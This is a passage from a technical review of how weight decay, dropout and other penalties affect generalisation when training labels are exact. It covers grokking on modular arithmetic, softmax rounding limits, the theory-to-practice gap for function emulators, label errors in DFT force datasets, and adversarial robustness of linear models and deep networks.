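| Fitted but did not generalise | 0.870 | 0.0000329 | 34,900 |
| Generalised | 2.363 | 0.000118 | 3,580 |
| Fitted, then lost the fit | 1.434 | 0.00125 | 560 |
| Never fitted | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 180 |

The run that generalised reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 8,300, or about 2.3 times 1/(ηλ). If the memorising run needed the same multiple of 1/(ηλ) to reach that accuracy, it would have taken about 81,000 updates, but it stopped after 24,000. The third network reached 94.8% training accuracy before weight decay reduced that accuracy to 20.4%.

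The other runs followed the same pattern. At weak to moderate weight decay, networks generalised within 24,000 updates if 1/(ηλ) was below roughly 9,200. In the fitted theory, networks can generalise only up to a weight decay of about 0.0007, and above about 0.00084 the networks could no longer keep fitting the training data. Learning rates above about 19 made training unstable.

In a grid of 1,890 small Transformers, each trained for 60,000 updates, the delay depended on 1/(ηλ) in the same way, although Transformers do not meet the theory's scaling condition. Those that generalised typically reached 80% held-out accuracy after 0.92/(ηλ) updates. The multiple therefore varies between networks, and 1/(ηλ) predicts how the delay changes with the settings better than it predicts the delay's length.

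The grid is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. To match the boundary between memorising and generalising, Pracher and colleagues had to slow their equation down by a factor of about 25, and in the fitted version Λ grows by only 0.03% before the network generalises. They treat the fitted values as effective quantities and do not claim to have measured feature growth this way.

Models with fixed features can also have delays proportional to 1/(ηλ), as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier linear student that kept some of its random starting weights is an example. Each step of weight decay multiplies those leftover weights by 1 − ηλ. After 1/(ηλ) steps, they have shrunk to about 37% of their original size, and the extra test error has fallen from 0.4 to 0.05. The student fitted its labels long before that.

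An experiment by Pracher and colleagues gives better evidence that features matter. They trained 40 pairs of networks on arithmetic modulo 97, using the same starting weights and training data within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates, they pushed the kernel of one network in each pair towards that of a network they had trained earlier. On average, the networks pushed in this way reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 updates, compared with 20,200 for the others. But the earlier network had trained on a different selection of examples, so matching its kernel may have provided extra information about the task.

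### Learning while the training loss is flat

Pracher and colleagues' theory applies to squared error, but most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found that features can also keep improving under cross-entropy after a network has fitted its training data. They trained 20 networks on arithmetic modulo 31, with weight decay and updates of a fixed length. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, while the networks classified every training pair correctly and their training loss varied by less than 8%.

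The network's hidden features could support accurate predictions on held-out pairs before its own output layer made them. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer on these features using only the training pairs, and it reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did.

This example counts against early stopping when labels are exact. Stopping when the training loss levelled off, or when held-out accuracy had not improved for a few thousand updates, would have left a network that got every held-out pair wrong.

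### Networks that generalise without weight decay

In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a two-layer network on modular addition, using 80% of the input pairs and no weight decay, and it reached perfect test accuracy. They argue that the network generalises by learning the task's symmetries, such as a + b = b + a, and that weight decay mainly refines the representation afterwards.

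A large training set makes these symmetries more useful. If it contains 80% of the pairs, about 80% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in it, so a network that ignores order can get most of them right. If it contains 20%, the network can get only about one in five right this way. When Hwang and Park added a penalty for breaking the symmetries, the unregularised network generalised up to 100 times sooner. Like data augmentation, that penalty gives the network information about the target function.

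The form of the input also matters. Prieto and colleagues replaced the separate symbol for each number with a random string of 14 binary digits, which made memorising harder. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularisation, although the labels had not changed.

There is also a theoretical argument against the need for weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which delayed generalisation can occur without it. In that model, regularisation can change the delay or prevent the student from ever reaching a given test error.

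### When rounding errors stop learning

Some unregularised networks fail because of the computer's arithmetic. Classifiers usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each output and divides by the total. Let m be the lead of the right answer, meaning its output minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(output) over all the wrong answers. The cross-entropy loss is then

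log(1 + e^(−m)).

This has the same form as the logistic loss, so without weight decay m keeps growing after the network has fitted every training pair. Prieto and colleagues found that updates after the fit mostly scale up the outputs, which doesn't change the predictions. When m exceeds about 16.6, e^(−m) is so small that 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The calculated loss is then zero, and the right answer's output no longer receives a gradient. The limit is about 5.5 in bfloat16 and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic.

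Prieto and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic modulo 113 without weight decay. When the networks trained on 40% of the pairs, rounding stopped learning before test accuracy had improved at all. With more pairs, accuracy improved until rounding set in, which happened later with 64-bit numbers. When the researchers set the gradients for the right answers to zero by hand, generalisation stopped in much the same way, which supports the explanation that rounding was the cause.

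They then replaced softmax with StableMax, which uses x + 1 in place of eˣ for positive outputs and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this change, the network trained on 40% of the pairs generalised without weight decay while its weights grew substantially.

However, StableMax also changes the loss. If the right output is 20 and the 112 wrong outputs are all −20, softmax gives the wrong answers a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, while StableMax gives them 20%. A network trained with StableMax therefore still has a sizeable training loss long after it classifies every pair correctly, and that loss can keep changing its features much as the error left by weight decay does. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from avoiding rounding.

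Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) provide a cleaner test in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. They kept the same loss but calculated it without losing the small term e^(−m). One of their tasks was a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard calculation, test accuracy climbed to 61%, then fell to 23% when the training loss jumped at about step 1,250. With the corrected calculation, test accuracy kept climbing to 85%.

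The jump comes from how rounding interacts with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running average of its recent gradients' size. While gradients are rounded to zero, this average shrinks. When a few examples drop back below the limit, their gradients return and Adam divides them by the now tiny average, which produces a huge step.

The corrected calculation also helps when weight decay is on. For addition modulo 31, all five of Barron and colleagues' networks generalised faster with the correction, and average test accuracy rose from 94% to 100%.

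Barron and colleagues showed that with Adam and weight decay, the lead m levels off near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. The default ε of 10⁻⁸ gives 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit, while 10⁻⁷ gives 16.1, just below it. Without weight decay, m keeps rising, so the standard calculation eventually fails however small the label noise is.

### Whether weight decay is necessary

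The next table gives the results for networks trained without weight decay, including those from *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of a network with only 12,000 weights.

| Study | Task | Share of pairs for training | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and Park | addition | 80% | perfect test accuracy |
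| *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* | addition modulo 10 | 80% | 20% of runs generalised |
| Prieto and colleagues, softmax | addition modulo 113 | 40% | no generalisation |
| Prieto and colleagues, StableMax | addition modulo 113 | 40% | generalised |
| Singh and colleagues, StableMax | addition modulo 107 | 30% | no generalisation in 15,000 iterations |

Weight decay is not necessary, but it becomes more useful as the training set shrinks. It can also make generalisation more reliable when most of the pairs are available. In the 12,000-weight network, 90% of the runs generalised with a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 20% at zero and none at 1.0.

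Training time explains some of the apparent failures. Singh and colleagues found no generalisation with 20% of the pairs after 30,000 iterations, even with weight decay, and they consider it impossible below 25%. But Manir and Rupa trained five one-layer Transformers on 20% of the pairs modulo 97, with the same learning rate and weight decay. All five reached 99% test accuracy between steps 32,000 and 80,000, so Singh and colleagues may have stopped training too early.

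Larger starting weights can also lengthen the delay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof that when the starting weights are multiplied by a large factor α and weight decay λ is weak, a network switches to a better solution after a time proportional to log(α)/λ. The formula gives no finite time when λ is zero. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which unregularised networks with large starting weights kept much of their initial random function.

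The role of weight decay depends on the loss and optimiser. Squared error has a finite target, so minimising it does not require the network's outputs to keep growing, and Prieto and colleagues mention earlier work in which shallow networks trained on squared error generalised late without regularisation. Weight decay strengths are also hard to compare across optimisers. Manir and Rupa's best value was 5.0 for the Transformer with AdamW (a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately) and 0.001 for the fully connected network with ordinary gradient descent and momentum.

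Small weights are not required for generalisation either. Prieto and colleagues' networks generalised while their weights were growing, and so did the networks that Singh and colleagues trained to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already generalised modulo 113. Singh and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the imitated probabilities contain information that the labels do not. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of width 512 all had a typical weight size of about 0.02 when they generalised, which suggests a threshold, but all five were trained with weight decay.

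Exact labels probably do reduce the need for weight decay. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on 80% of the pairs after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training label but got essentially all the held-out pairs wrong, whereas Hwang and Park's network generalised when trained on the same share of pairs with exact labels. The two studies differ in other ways, so label noise may not fully explain the different results.

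A small amount of weight decay is worth trying with exact labels, even if the network already fits them perfectly. Weaker decay needs more updates to take effect. With plain gradient descent, if the number of updates multiplied by ηλ (the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient) is far below 1, weight decay has hardly shrunk the weights, and the run differs little from one without it.

### Choosing among features

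In linear regression on fixed features, an L2 penalty can only change how much weight each feature gets. In a network, weight decay can also decide which features form. Wang and colleagues show how this happens in a simplified model of early training. A hidden unit has one weight for a given wave in each of its two inputs and one in its output. Gradient descent makes each of the three grow in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks all of them. If all three equal x, then

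rate of change of x = Cx² − λx,

where C is a positive constant. The wave grows if x starts above λ/C and dies out if it starts below. Stronger weight decay therefore leaves fewer waves, and a unit that starts with no wave above the threshold fades away. None of this requires any noise in the labels.

Weight decay also affects how many units a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on addition modulo 31. With Adam and ordinary weight decay, the first layer had the equivalent of about 154 active units, and about 84 units were almost unused. A unit fell out of use when its gradient was small compared with the pull of weight decay. Nearly all 256 units stayed in use when Sager and colleagues either scaled each unit's weight decay to match its gradient or gave all units gradients of equal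 size.

All of these networks learned to add with waves, and their test accuracy was similar, at 99.8% for the network with unused units and 97.6% for the one with equal gradients. When Sager and colleagues removed first-layer units, starting with the least used, the network with unused units kept its test accuracy above 90% until it had lost 62% of them, while the other could lose only 20%. The network with unused units also learned subtraction faster afterwards, in 640 passes through the data instead of 1,540. But when they removed units at random, the network with equal gradients, which used all its units, held up better.

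## How much exact samples can tell a network about a function

Scientists often train a network to replace a slow computer program. They run the program on thousands of inputs, train the network on the results and then use the network, called an emulator, for all further inputs. If the program is deterministic, the labels are about as exact as labels can be. But the program's inputs are usually continuous quantities, such as a density or a length, so there are gaps between the inputs it was run on.

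### What the samples leave open

Suppose a student knows the exact value of a function at N points, where each of the d inputs lies between 0 and 1. Another point picked at random has a probability of at least one half of differing from every sample by more than N^(−1/d)/4 in at least one input. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) prove this in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* by drawing a cube with that half-width around each sample. Together, the cubes fill at most half of the space.

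Two different functions can agree at every sample if they differ only inside such a gap. For example, one function can be zero outside the gap and rise to a peak in the middle, and the other can be its negative. Both are zero at every sample, so any method must return the same answer for both, whatever its architecture, penalty or training procedure. At the peak, that answer is wrong by at least the peak's height for one of the two functions.

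With 1,000 samples, the half-width of the gap is 0.00025 for one input and 0.105 for eight. With eight inputs, the gap therefore covers about a fifth of each input's range, and if we know only that the function's slope never exceeds 1, the bump can be 0.105 high. To guarantee an error below 0.01 at every point, we would need more than 25⁸ samples, or about 150 billion.

The same samples can guarantee a much smaller error if we know more about the function. In the earlier example with one input, 1,000 evenly spaced samples and a slope of at most 5, the function could stray by 0.0025 between samples. If we also know that the slope changes at a rate of at most 10, joining the samples with straight lines gives an error of at most 10 × 0.001²/8, or 0.00000125, which is 2,000 times smaller.

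### How the best rate changes as noise disappears

DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, calculated how the best achievable error depends on the function's smoothness and the noise in the samples. Older results covered noisy and exact samples separately. The formulas for noisy samples included the noise level in an unspecified constant, so setting the noise to zero did not give the exact-sample result.

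Let s be the number of derivatives of the function that stay within a fixed bound, m the number of samples and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Up to constant factors, the smallest root-mean-square error that any method can guarantee for all such functions is

m^(−s/d) + (σ²/m)^(s/(2s+d)),

as long as the second term is below 1. The first term comes from the gaps between samples and the second from the noise. The table gives both for a function with two inputs, two bounded derivatives and noise of 0.001, leaving out the constants.

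| Samples | Error from gaps | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

The two terms are equal when the noise σ equals m^(−s/d), the error that exact samples would leave. Slightly wrong labels therefore give about the same error as exact ones until the emulator becomes about as accurate as its labels. Kernel regression has a similar crossover.

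Exact labels help most when the function is smooth and has few inputs, because the exponent for exact samples is 1 + 2s/d times the exponent for noisy ones. That ratio is 3 in the table, but only 1.25 for a function with eight inputs and only one bounded derivative. For that function, ten times as much data divides the error by 1.33 with exact labels and by 1.26 with noisy ones.

*Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs* (2026) explains the faster rate. When labels are noisy, the best strategy is to average over neighbouring samples, which blurs the function, whereas a student with exact labels can use the nearest one. *Universal, sample-optimal algorithms for recovery of anisotropic functions from i.i.d. samples* (2026) also describes the rates for noisy data as typically much slower. The methods it studies use exact random samples and do not need to know in advance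 how smooth the function is in each direction. All these rates are for well-designed methods, and a network trained in the usual way may not reach them.

### Adcock and Dexter's experiments

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, measured how closely ordinary networks approximate known functions of one to eight inputs. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on each function's values at random points, usually up to about 1,000. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 20 units to 20 layers of 800. The main experiments used no regularisation penalty, and each result is an average over 20 runs. They report the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the function, so an error of 0.001 means about three correct digits.

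The rival method was compressed sensing, which writes the function as a weighted sum of about 3,000 polynomials. Among the sums that match the samples closely, it chooses the one whose coefficients have the smallest weighted L1 norm. This norm adds up the sizes of the coefficients, with larger weights for more complicated polynomials. The weight is 1 for a constant, 3 for a polynomial of degree 4 in one input, and 9 for a product of two such polynomials in different inputs. A smooth function has only a few large coefficients, most of them on simple polynomials, so minimising the norm builds in the assumption that the function is smooth.

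| Function | Inputs | Best networks | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very smooth, same dependence on every input | 8 | about 3 digits | nearly 8 digits |
| Less smooth, uneven dependence on the inputs | 8 | error of about 0.004 | error of about 0.02 |
| Jump from 0 to 1 across a plane | 2 and 4 | at most 2 digits | does not converge |

The networks' error of roughly 10⁻³ in the first row can't be due to a lack of information, because compressed sensing, which assumes a smooth function, reached roughly 10⁻⁸ with the same number of samples. Adcock and Dexter blame standard training methods, although they do not estimate how much of the error comes from training and how much from sampling. The table suggests that almost none of it comes from sampling if the function is assumed to be smooth. In the other two rows, that assumption is less accurate, and the networks do better.

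Two details of the comparison favour compressed sensing. Adcock and Dexter set its matching tolerance using the function's true coefficients, which nobody would know in practice. They also stopped most of the networks once the training loss, a mean squared error, reached 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is a mild form of early stopping. At that point a network still misses a typical training label by about 0.0007, enough to affect the third or fourth digit. But even the networks that were trained in higher precision and continued to a loss of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, a typical miss of 0.00000002, still rarely achieved accuracy beyond four digits.

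Some large networks also overfitted exact labels. The output of a network with 20 layers of 200 units had a tall spike between the samples, and the output of one with 20 layers of 800 units had many, although both networks reached the target training loss. With eight inputs, test error grew in networks that were both deep and wide.

Weight decay did not solve the problem. On a smooth function of one input, a small amount made no difference to a network with ten layers of 100 units, and larger amounts made it less accurate and slower to train. In theory, a different penalty could work. Adcock and Dexter proved that there is a network whose hidden layers approximate polynomials and which, when its output layer is trained with the weighted L1 penalty, matches the guaranteed accuracy of compressed sensing up to a constant factor. They do not recommend it as a practical method, because it does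 no better than compressed sensing and is just as poor on functions with jumps. Their proof does show that a penalty can be very useful with exact labels if it is based on a correct description of the function.

### The theory-to-practice gap

Mathematicians have proved that small networks can approximate many functions very closely, but their proofs assume full knowledge of the function, and a student has only samples of it. We can compare the two situations using two rates. The parameter rate is α if the best network with n non-zero weights has an error of at most n^(−α) at every input. The sample rate is β if some method, given N exact values of any function with that parameter rate, can guarantee an error at most proportional to N^(−β).

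For polynomials the two rates agree, once we count coefficients as parameters. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, showed that for ReLU networks they can be far apart. However large α is, the sample rate is at most 1/d for worst-point error and 3/2 for root-mean-square error. Grohs and colleagues later sharpened the second limit. If the networks may have three or more layers and their weights lie between −1 and 1, the limits are

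- (1/d) × α/(α + k) for worst-point error;
- 1/2 + (1/d) × α/(α + k) for root-mean-square error,

where k is half the largest allowed number of layers, rounded down.

The proof uses the hidden bump. A small network can compute a narrow bump, so a function can contain one even if a small network approximates it. Because the weights are limited, a narrow bump cannot be very tall, which produces the term with α and k. The bump fills a share of the input space proportional to 1/N, so its root-mean-square size is its height multiplied by about N^(−1/2), which adds the 1/2.

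Suppose there are eight inputs, α is 4 and the networks have at most four layers, so k is 2. The table shows what it takes to make the error ten times smaller.

| What increases | Rate | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the best network | 4 | 1.8 times |
| Samples, for root-mean-square error | at most 0.58 | at least 52 times |
| Samples, for worst-point error | at most 0.083 | at least a trillion times |

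An emulator can therefore be accurate on average without any guarantee that it is accurate everywhere. Grohs and Voigtlaender also proved that a root-mean-square rate of 1/(2 + 2/α), or 0.4 in this example, can be achieved in principle, though perhaps not by a method that runs in a reasonable time.

Some emulators, called neural operators, take a whole function as input, such as the initial temperature at every point of a metal rod, so they in effect have infinitely many inputs. For the two common families that Grohs and colleagues studied, the root-mean-square rate is at most 1/2, and the worst-point error has no guaranteed rate of the form N^(−β).

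Grohs and Voigtlaender say that weight decay will not help, because similar limits hold when the approximating networks must have small squared weights. This is consistent with the result on the weighted L1 penalty, because the limits apply when all we know about a function is that a small network approximates it, while Adcock and Dexter's theorem covers a much narrower class of very smooth functions.

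### Regularisers in scientific emulators

Some emulators of deterministic programs still use the usual regularisers. *Accurate neural network emulator for primordial light element abundances* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) presents BBNet, which uses four physical quantities to predict how much helium and deuterium formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang. The researchers ran each of two existing programs 20,000 times and used 80% of the results for training. They regularised BBNet with a dropout rate of 0.3, a weight decay of 0.00001 and a smoothness penalty on the difference between its outputs for an input and for a slightly shifted copy of it.

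BBNet's root-mean-square error is just under 0.02% for helium and between 0.05% and 0.08% for deuterium, while astronomers' measurements of both are uncertain by just over 1%. BBNet's errors were measured with the regularised network, so they do not show that it needed dropout. Weight decay can hardly have mattered, because it shrank the weights by no more than 0.015% before the training loss settled. With a learning rate of 0.00005, it shrinks them by 5 parts in ten billion per update, and the loss settled within 300 passes, or about 300,000 updates.

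Direct tests of dropout on computed labels are rarer. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) reports one with 80,000 training examples, intended to find out whether the networks had more units than they needed. Error rose roughly in proportion to the dropout rate, even at low rates, although one of the models seemed to benefit somewhat.

Tuning results also support this. In *Cosmological constraints from the Minkowski functionals of the BOSS CMASS galaxy sample* (2025), none of 200 trials that varied the dropout rate, weight decay, learning rate and network size improved on the default settings. The two tuned networks in *Computationally Efficient Optimisation of Elbow-Type Draft Tube Using Neural Network Surrogates* (2024) do not use dropout, and they predict the flow through the outlet of a water turbine with errors below 5%. Both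 use early stopping, though, which the paper describes as competing with dropout to prevent overfitting.

Yang, Bird and colleagues (2025), in *Design and optimization of neural networks for multifidelity cosmological emulation*, trained networks to predict how matter clusters in the universe, tuning an L2 penalty between 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. Together with several other changes, this reduced the mean error to less than a fifth of that of their earlier emulator, which did not use a neural network. They seem to have expected only a very weak penalty to be useful, but the range did not include zero, so the search could not test whether the networks needed a penalty.

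Climate emulators are different because their labels contain noise. Weather is chaotic, so two simulations of the same emissions scenario differ, and the emulator can't predict the difference because its input describes only the scenario. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) found that a neural network overfitted this noise when each label was an average of only two simulations, and this put it at a disadvantage against a linear method. Averaging 50 simulations rather than two reduces the noise variance 25-fold, and networks trained on those averages reproduced very little of the noise.

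### Numerical error in computed labels

Deterministic programs can also be wrong. Chemists train networks to predict the forces on the atoms of a molecule, with labels from density functional theory, the standard approximate method for such calculations. The forces within an isolated molecule must add up to zero. In *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025) found several large datasets in which the forces do not. They recalculated the forces for 1,000 random structures from each of four of these datasets, using the same theory but stricter numerical settings. The differences are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

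| Dataset | Root-mean-square difference |
|---|---|
| ANI-1x (the part with the more detailed calculations) | 33.2 |
| Transition1x | 26.9 (4.0 without a few outliers) |
| AIMNet2 | 4.8 |
| SPICE | 1.7 |

The best general-purpose networks have errors of about 10 in the same units, so the labels in ANI-1x are less accurate than the networks that chemists hope to train. The label errors came mainly from a shortcut that older versions of the software used to calculate the interactions between electrons, and from numerical integration grids that were too coarse.

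Label errors also make progress hard to measure. If they are unrelated to the network's own errors, a network with a true error of 10 would appear to have an error of 34.7 on ANI-1x, and halving its true error would reduce the apparent error only to 33.6. *Application-specific Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Baghishov, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) compared training labels of different precision and avoided part of this problem by testing every model on labels of one fixed precision. More precise labels take more computing time, and DeVore and colleagues' formula suggests there is little to gain from making them much more precise than the model can be.

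A repeatable numerical error is a fixed function of the input, so the labels are exact in the sense used here, but they are samples of a slightly different function from the one the chemist wants. The network will learn the error as part of the function if it varies smoothly from one structure to the next, but an error that varies erratically acts like random noise.

A network does not always reproduce its program's errors. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, trained networks only on the output of crude solvers for physical equations, and in some settings the networks were closer to an accurate solution than the solvers were. In one example, which can be worked out by hand, a wave moves half a grid cell per time step. The emulator has two weights and predicts each new value as a weighted sum of the old value and its neighbour's.

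An emulator trained on waves eight cells long can match a common crude solver exactly on those waves, with weights of 0.551 and 0.347. On waves four cells long, the solver's error after one step is 52% of the wave's height, while the emulator's is 39%. The solver damps and delays short waves too much, and the emulator's simpler formula happens to do so less. A test against the crude solver would count this improvement as an error. Koehler and Thuerey stress that the effect depends on the equation, the solver and the network, so it is not a general reason to train on inaccurate labels.

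### When a penalty adds information

With exact samples, a penalty can help by favouring the better functions among those that fit every sample. The weighted L1 norm does this for very smooth functions. BBNet's smoothness penalty has a similar aim, which is reasonable because the amounts of helium and deuterium change gradually with the four inputs. Dropout is not based on any comparable knowledge about the function.

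Even a well-chosen penalty can make the fit less accurate if it is too strong. A ridge penalty of 0.001 shrinks the weight of a feature with variance 1 by 0.1%, which is already more than BBNet's whole error, and shrinks the weight of a feature with variance 0.01 by 9%. An emulator that has to be accurate to four digits can therefore use only a very weak ridge penalty.

The loss affects how much blurring occurs. BBNet trains mainly on the mean absolute error instead of the squared error. Suppose the label is 2x, where x is normally distributed with variance 1, and the student predicts wx. The mean absolute error is about 0.8 × |w − 2|, and BBNet's smoothness penalty, with its published settings, would add 0.00004w². Reducing w slightly below 2 lowers the penalty by 0.00016 per unit but raises the error by 0.8 per unit, so the best weight is still exactly 2. With the squared error, the same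 penalty would move the best weight slightly below 2.

Exact labels make it easier to decide whether to use a penalty, because the error on held-out samples contains no label noise. Someone tuning an emulator can compare several penalty strengths, including zero, and keep the most accurate. But held-out samples can miss a failure confined to a small region. If an emulator is badly wrong in a region that fills 1/16,000 of the input space, 2,000 random test points have only about a 12% chance of including one from that region.

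## Attacked inputs, shifted data and minority groups

Most of the results so far concern average error on new inputs from the same source as the training inputs. A network can have low average error and still fail on inputs that someone has slightly altered, on inputs from a different source, or on rare kinds of input. Even with exact labels, a penalty that doesn't reduce average error can help in these cases.

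### A linear model under attack

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to make the prediction as wrong as possible. Robust risk is the average test error when an attacker may do this to every input without changing its true label. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) worked out the robust risk of ridge regression with exact labels in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*.

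The setting is the earlier linear one, with n examples, d independent features (here Gaussian) and true weights of length 1. The attacker may move each input a distance of up to ε at right angles to the true weights, because such a move leaves the label unchanged.

The student's weights have a part along the true weights and a part at right angles to them. Let A be the squared amount by which the first part falls short of the true weights, and Q the squared length of the second part. The ordinary test error, or standard risk, is S = A + Q, which counts both equally. But an attacker can exploit only the part at right angles. Moving the input by ε along it changes the prediction by ε√Q, and the attacker picks whichever direction adds to the existing error. Averaging the square of the enlarged error gives

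robust risk = S + 1.6ε√(SQ) + ε²Q,

where 1.6 is 2√(2/π), rounded.

A ridge penalty lowers Q and raises A. When labels are exact, the net effect never reduces standard risk. Donhauser and colleagues' formulas imply that a small enough penalty always reduces robust risk if d is greater than n. A small penalty λ lowers Q in proportion to λ but raises S only in proportion to λ², because S is flat at its minimum.

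Suppose there are twice as many features as examples and ε is 0.4. With 1,000 examples, a typical input has a length of about 45, so the attack moves it by less than 1% of that length. The minimum-norm interpolator recovers half of the true weights' length, so A is 0.25, and Q is also 0.25. Its standard risk is 0.50 and its robust risk is about 0.77. Multiplying all its weights by 0.75 raises A to 0.39 and lowers Q to 0.14. The standard risk rises to 0.53, but the robust risk falls to 0.73.

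Scaling stands in for ridge regression here because it is easy to work out by hand. The table also gives results for ridge regression itself, calculated from Donhauser and colleagues' formulas using the penalty that minimises robust risk.

| Features per example | Student | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No penalty | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | No penalty, weights scaled by 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
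| 2 | Ridge penalty of 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 5 | No penalty | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 5 | Ridge penalty of 7.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A student that always predicts zero has a robust risk of 1, since the attacker cannot change its predictions. With five features per example, the interpolator's robust risk is above 1, and that of the student trained with the best penalty is only slightly below 1. The penalty therefore helps, but only modestly, in these examples.

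### A shift that all inputs share

Test inputs may also differ from training inputs without an attacker, for example because a sensor has drifted. Suppose every test input shifts by the same vector, again at right angles to the true weights. The student's existing errors are as often positive as negative, so the shift adds to some and subtracts from others, and the middle term of the formula disappears. The worst shift of length ε gives an error of S + ε²Q.

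With two features per example and a shift of length 0.4, the interpolator's error is 0.54, and the best ridge penalty lowers it by less than 1%. With a shift of length 2, the error is 1.50, and a penalty of 5 lowers it to 0.89. Whether a penalty is worthwhile therefore depends on how far the data are likely to shift, which the training set does not show.

### What wrong labels add

Mislabelled examples can make a student much easier to attack even when they barely affect its average error. The earlier linear model, with 10 strong features and 100,000 weak ones, used its weak features to fit the label errors in 1,000 examples. Suppose the true label depends only on the strong features and the label errors have standard deviation s. The weight vector that fits the errors then has a length of about 3.2s. It typically changes the prediction at a new input by only 0.1s, but an attacker can move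 the input in the direction of this vector. A move of length 1, about a tenth of the input's length, changes the prediction by 3.2s.

Exact labels reduce this weakness but do not remove it. The student still uses its weak features to fit the roughly 9% of each training label that its strong weights miss, so the attack can change the prediction by about 0.3 times the label's standard deviation.

### Attacks on classifiers

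For classification, Donhauser and colleagues used adversarial training, or training on attacked copies of the inputs. One experiment used 1,000 examples with 8,000 features each. The label was the sign of the first feature, and the attacker could change each feature by up to 0.1. Once the classifier got every attacked training example right, lowering the ridge penalty much further raised both standard and robust risk. Running gradient descent for too long without a penalty had the same effect.

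These attacks can push about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary without changing their labels, which makes those labels wrong. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the test with attacks that left the first feature alone, so that every label remained exact. The robust risk was about the same, and a penalty still helped. They also derived large-sample formulas that predict this benefit.

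They conjecture, with support from simulations, that a penalty leads to sparser weights. Compare two sets of irrelevant weights, both of length 1. If all the weight is on one feature, an attack of 0.1 per feature changes the output by 0.1. If the weight is spread evenly over 8,000 features, the same attack changes the output by 8.9, although both sets have the same effect on random inputs. Without a penalty, training approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which spreads its weights over many features to fit even the hardest training example. With a strong penalty, the average margin matters more, and fewer features are enough.

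The benefit of a penalty depends on the type of attack and training. A penalty made almost no difference when the attack was limited in total length instead of per feature. It also did not help classifiers trained on unaltered inputs, whose robust risk was at its maximum once features outnumbered examples. Flipping some training labels lowered the unpenalised classifier's robust risk, because the classifier could no longer reach the maximum-margin solution. A tuned penalty always gave a lower robust risk than this.

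*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, 2022) shows that in some settings, gradient descent's bias towards large margins leads two-layer ReLU networks to solutions that small adversarial changes to the input can fool, even though a robust network could classify the same training set correctly.

### Early stopping on cleaned digits

Donhauser and colleagues also tested networks with one hidden layer on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 3. To remove doubtful images, they trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units and discarded every image that any of them needed more than 100 passes to fit. They then trained networks with up to about 10,000 hidden units on 2,000 of the remaining images and attacked the test images.

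Donhauser and colleagues' plot shows that stopping early still improved robust accuracy, but by at most about five percentage points. They compared the best robust test accuracy during training with the final one, so the gain could not be negative, and chance fluctuations would have produced a small gain anyway. The cleaning also removed difficult images, not just mislabelled ones. This evidence about shallow networks is suggestive, but weaker than the linear theorem, where the labels are exact by construction.

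### Robust overfitting in deep networks

The effect is much larger in deep networks. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robust test error falls during adversarial training and then rises, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate. This is known as robust overfitting. In the table, the attacker could change each colour value (0 to 255) by the amount shown.

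| Images | Size of attack | Lowest robust error during training | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

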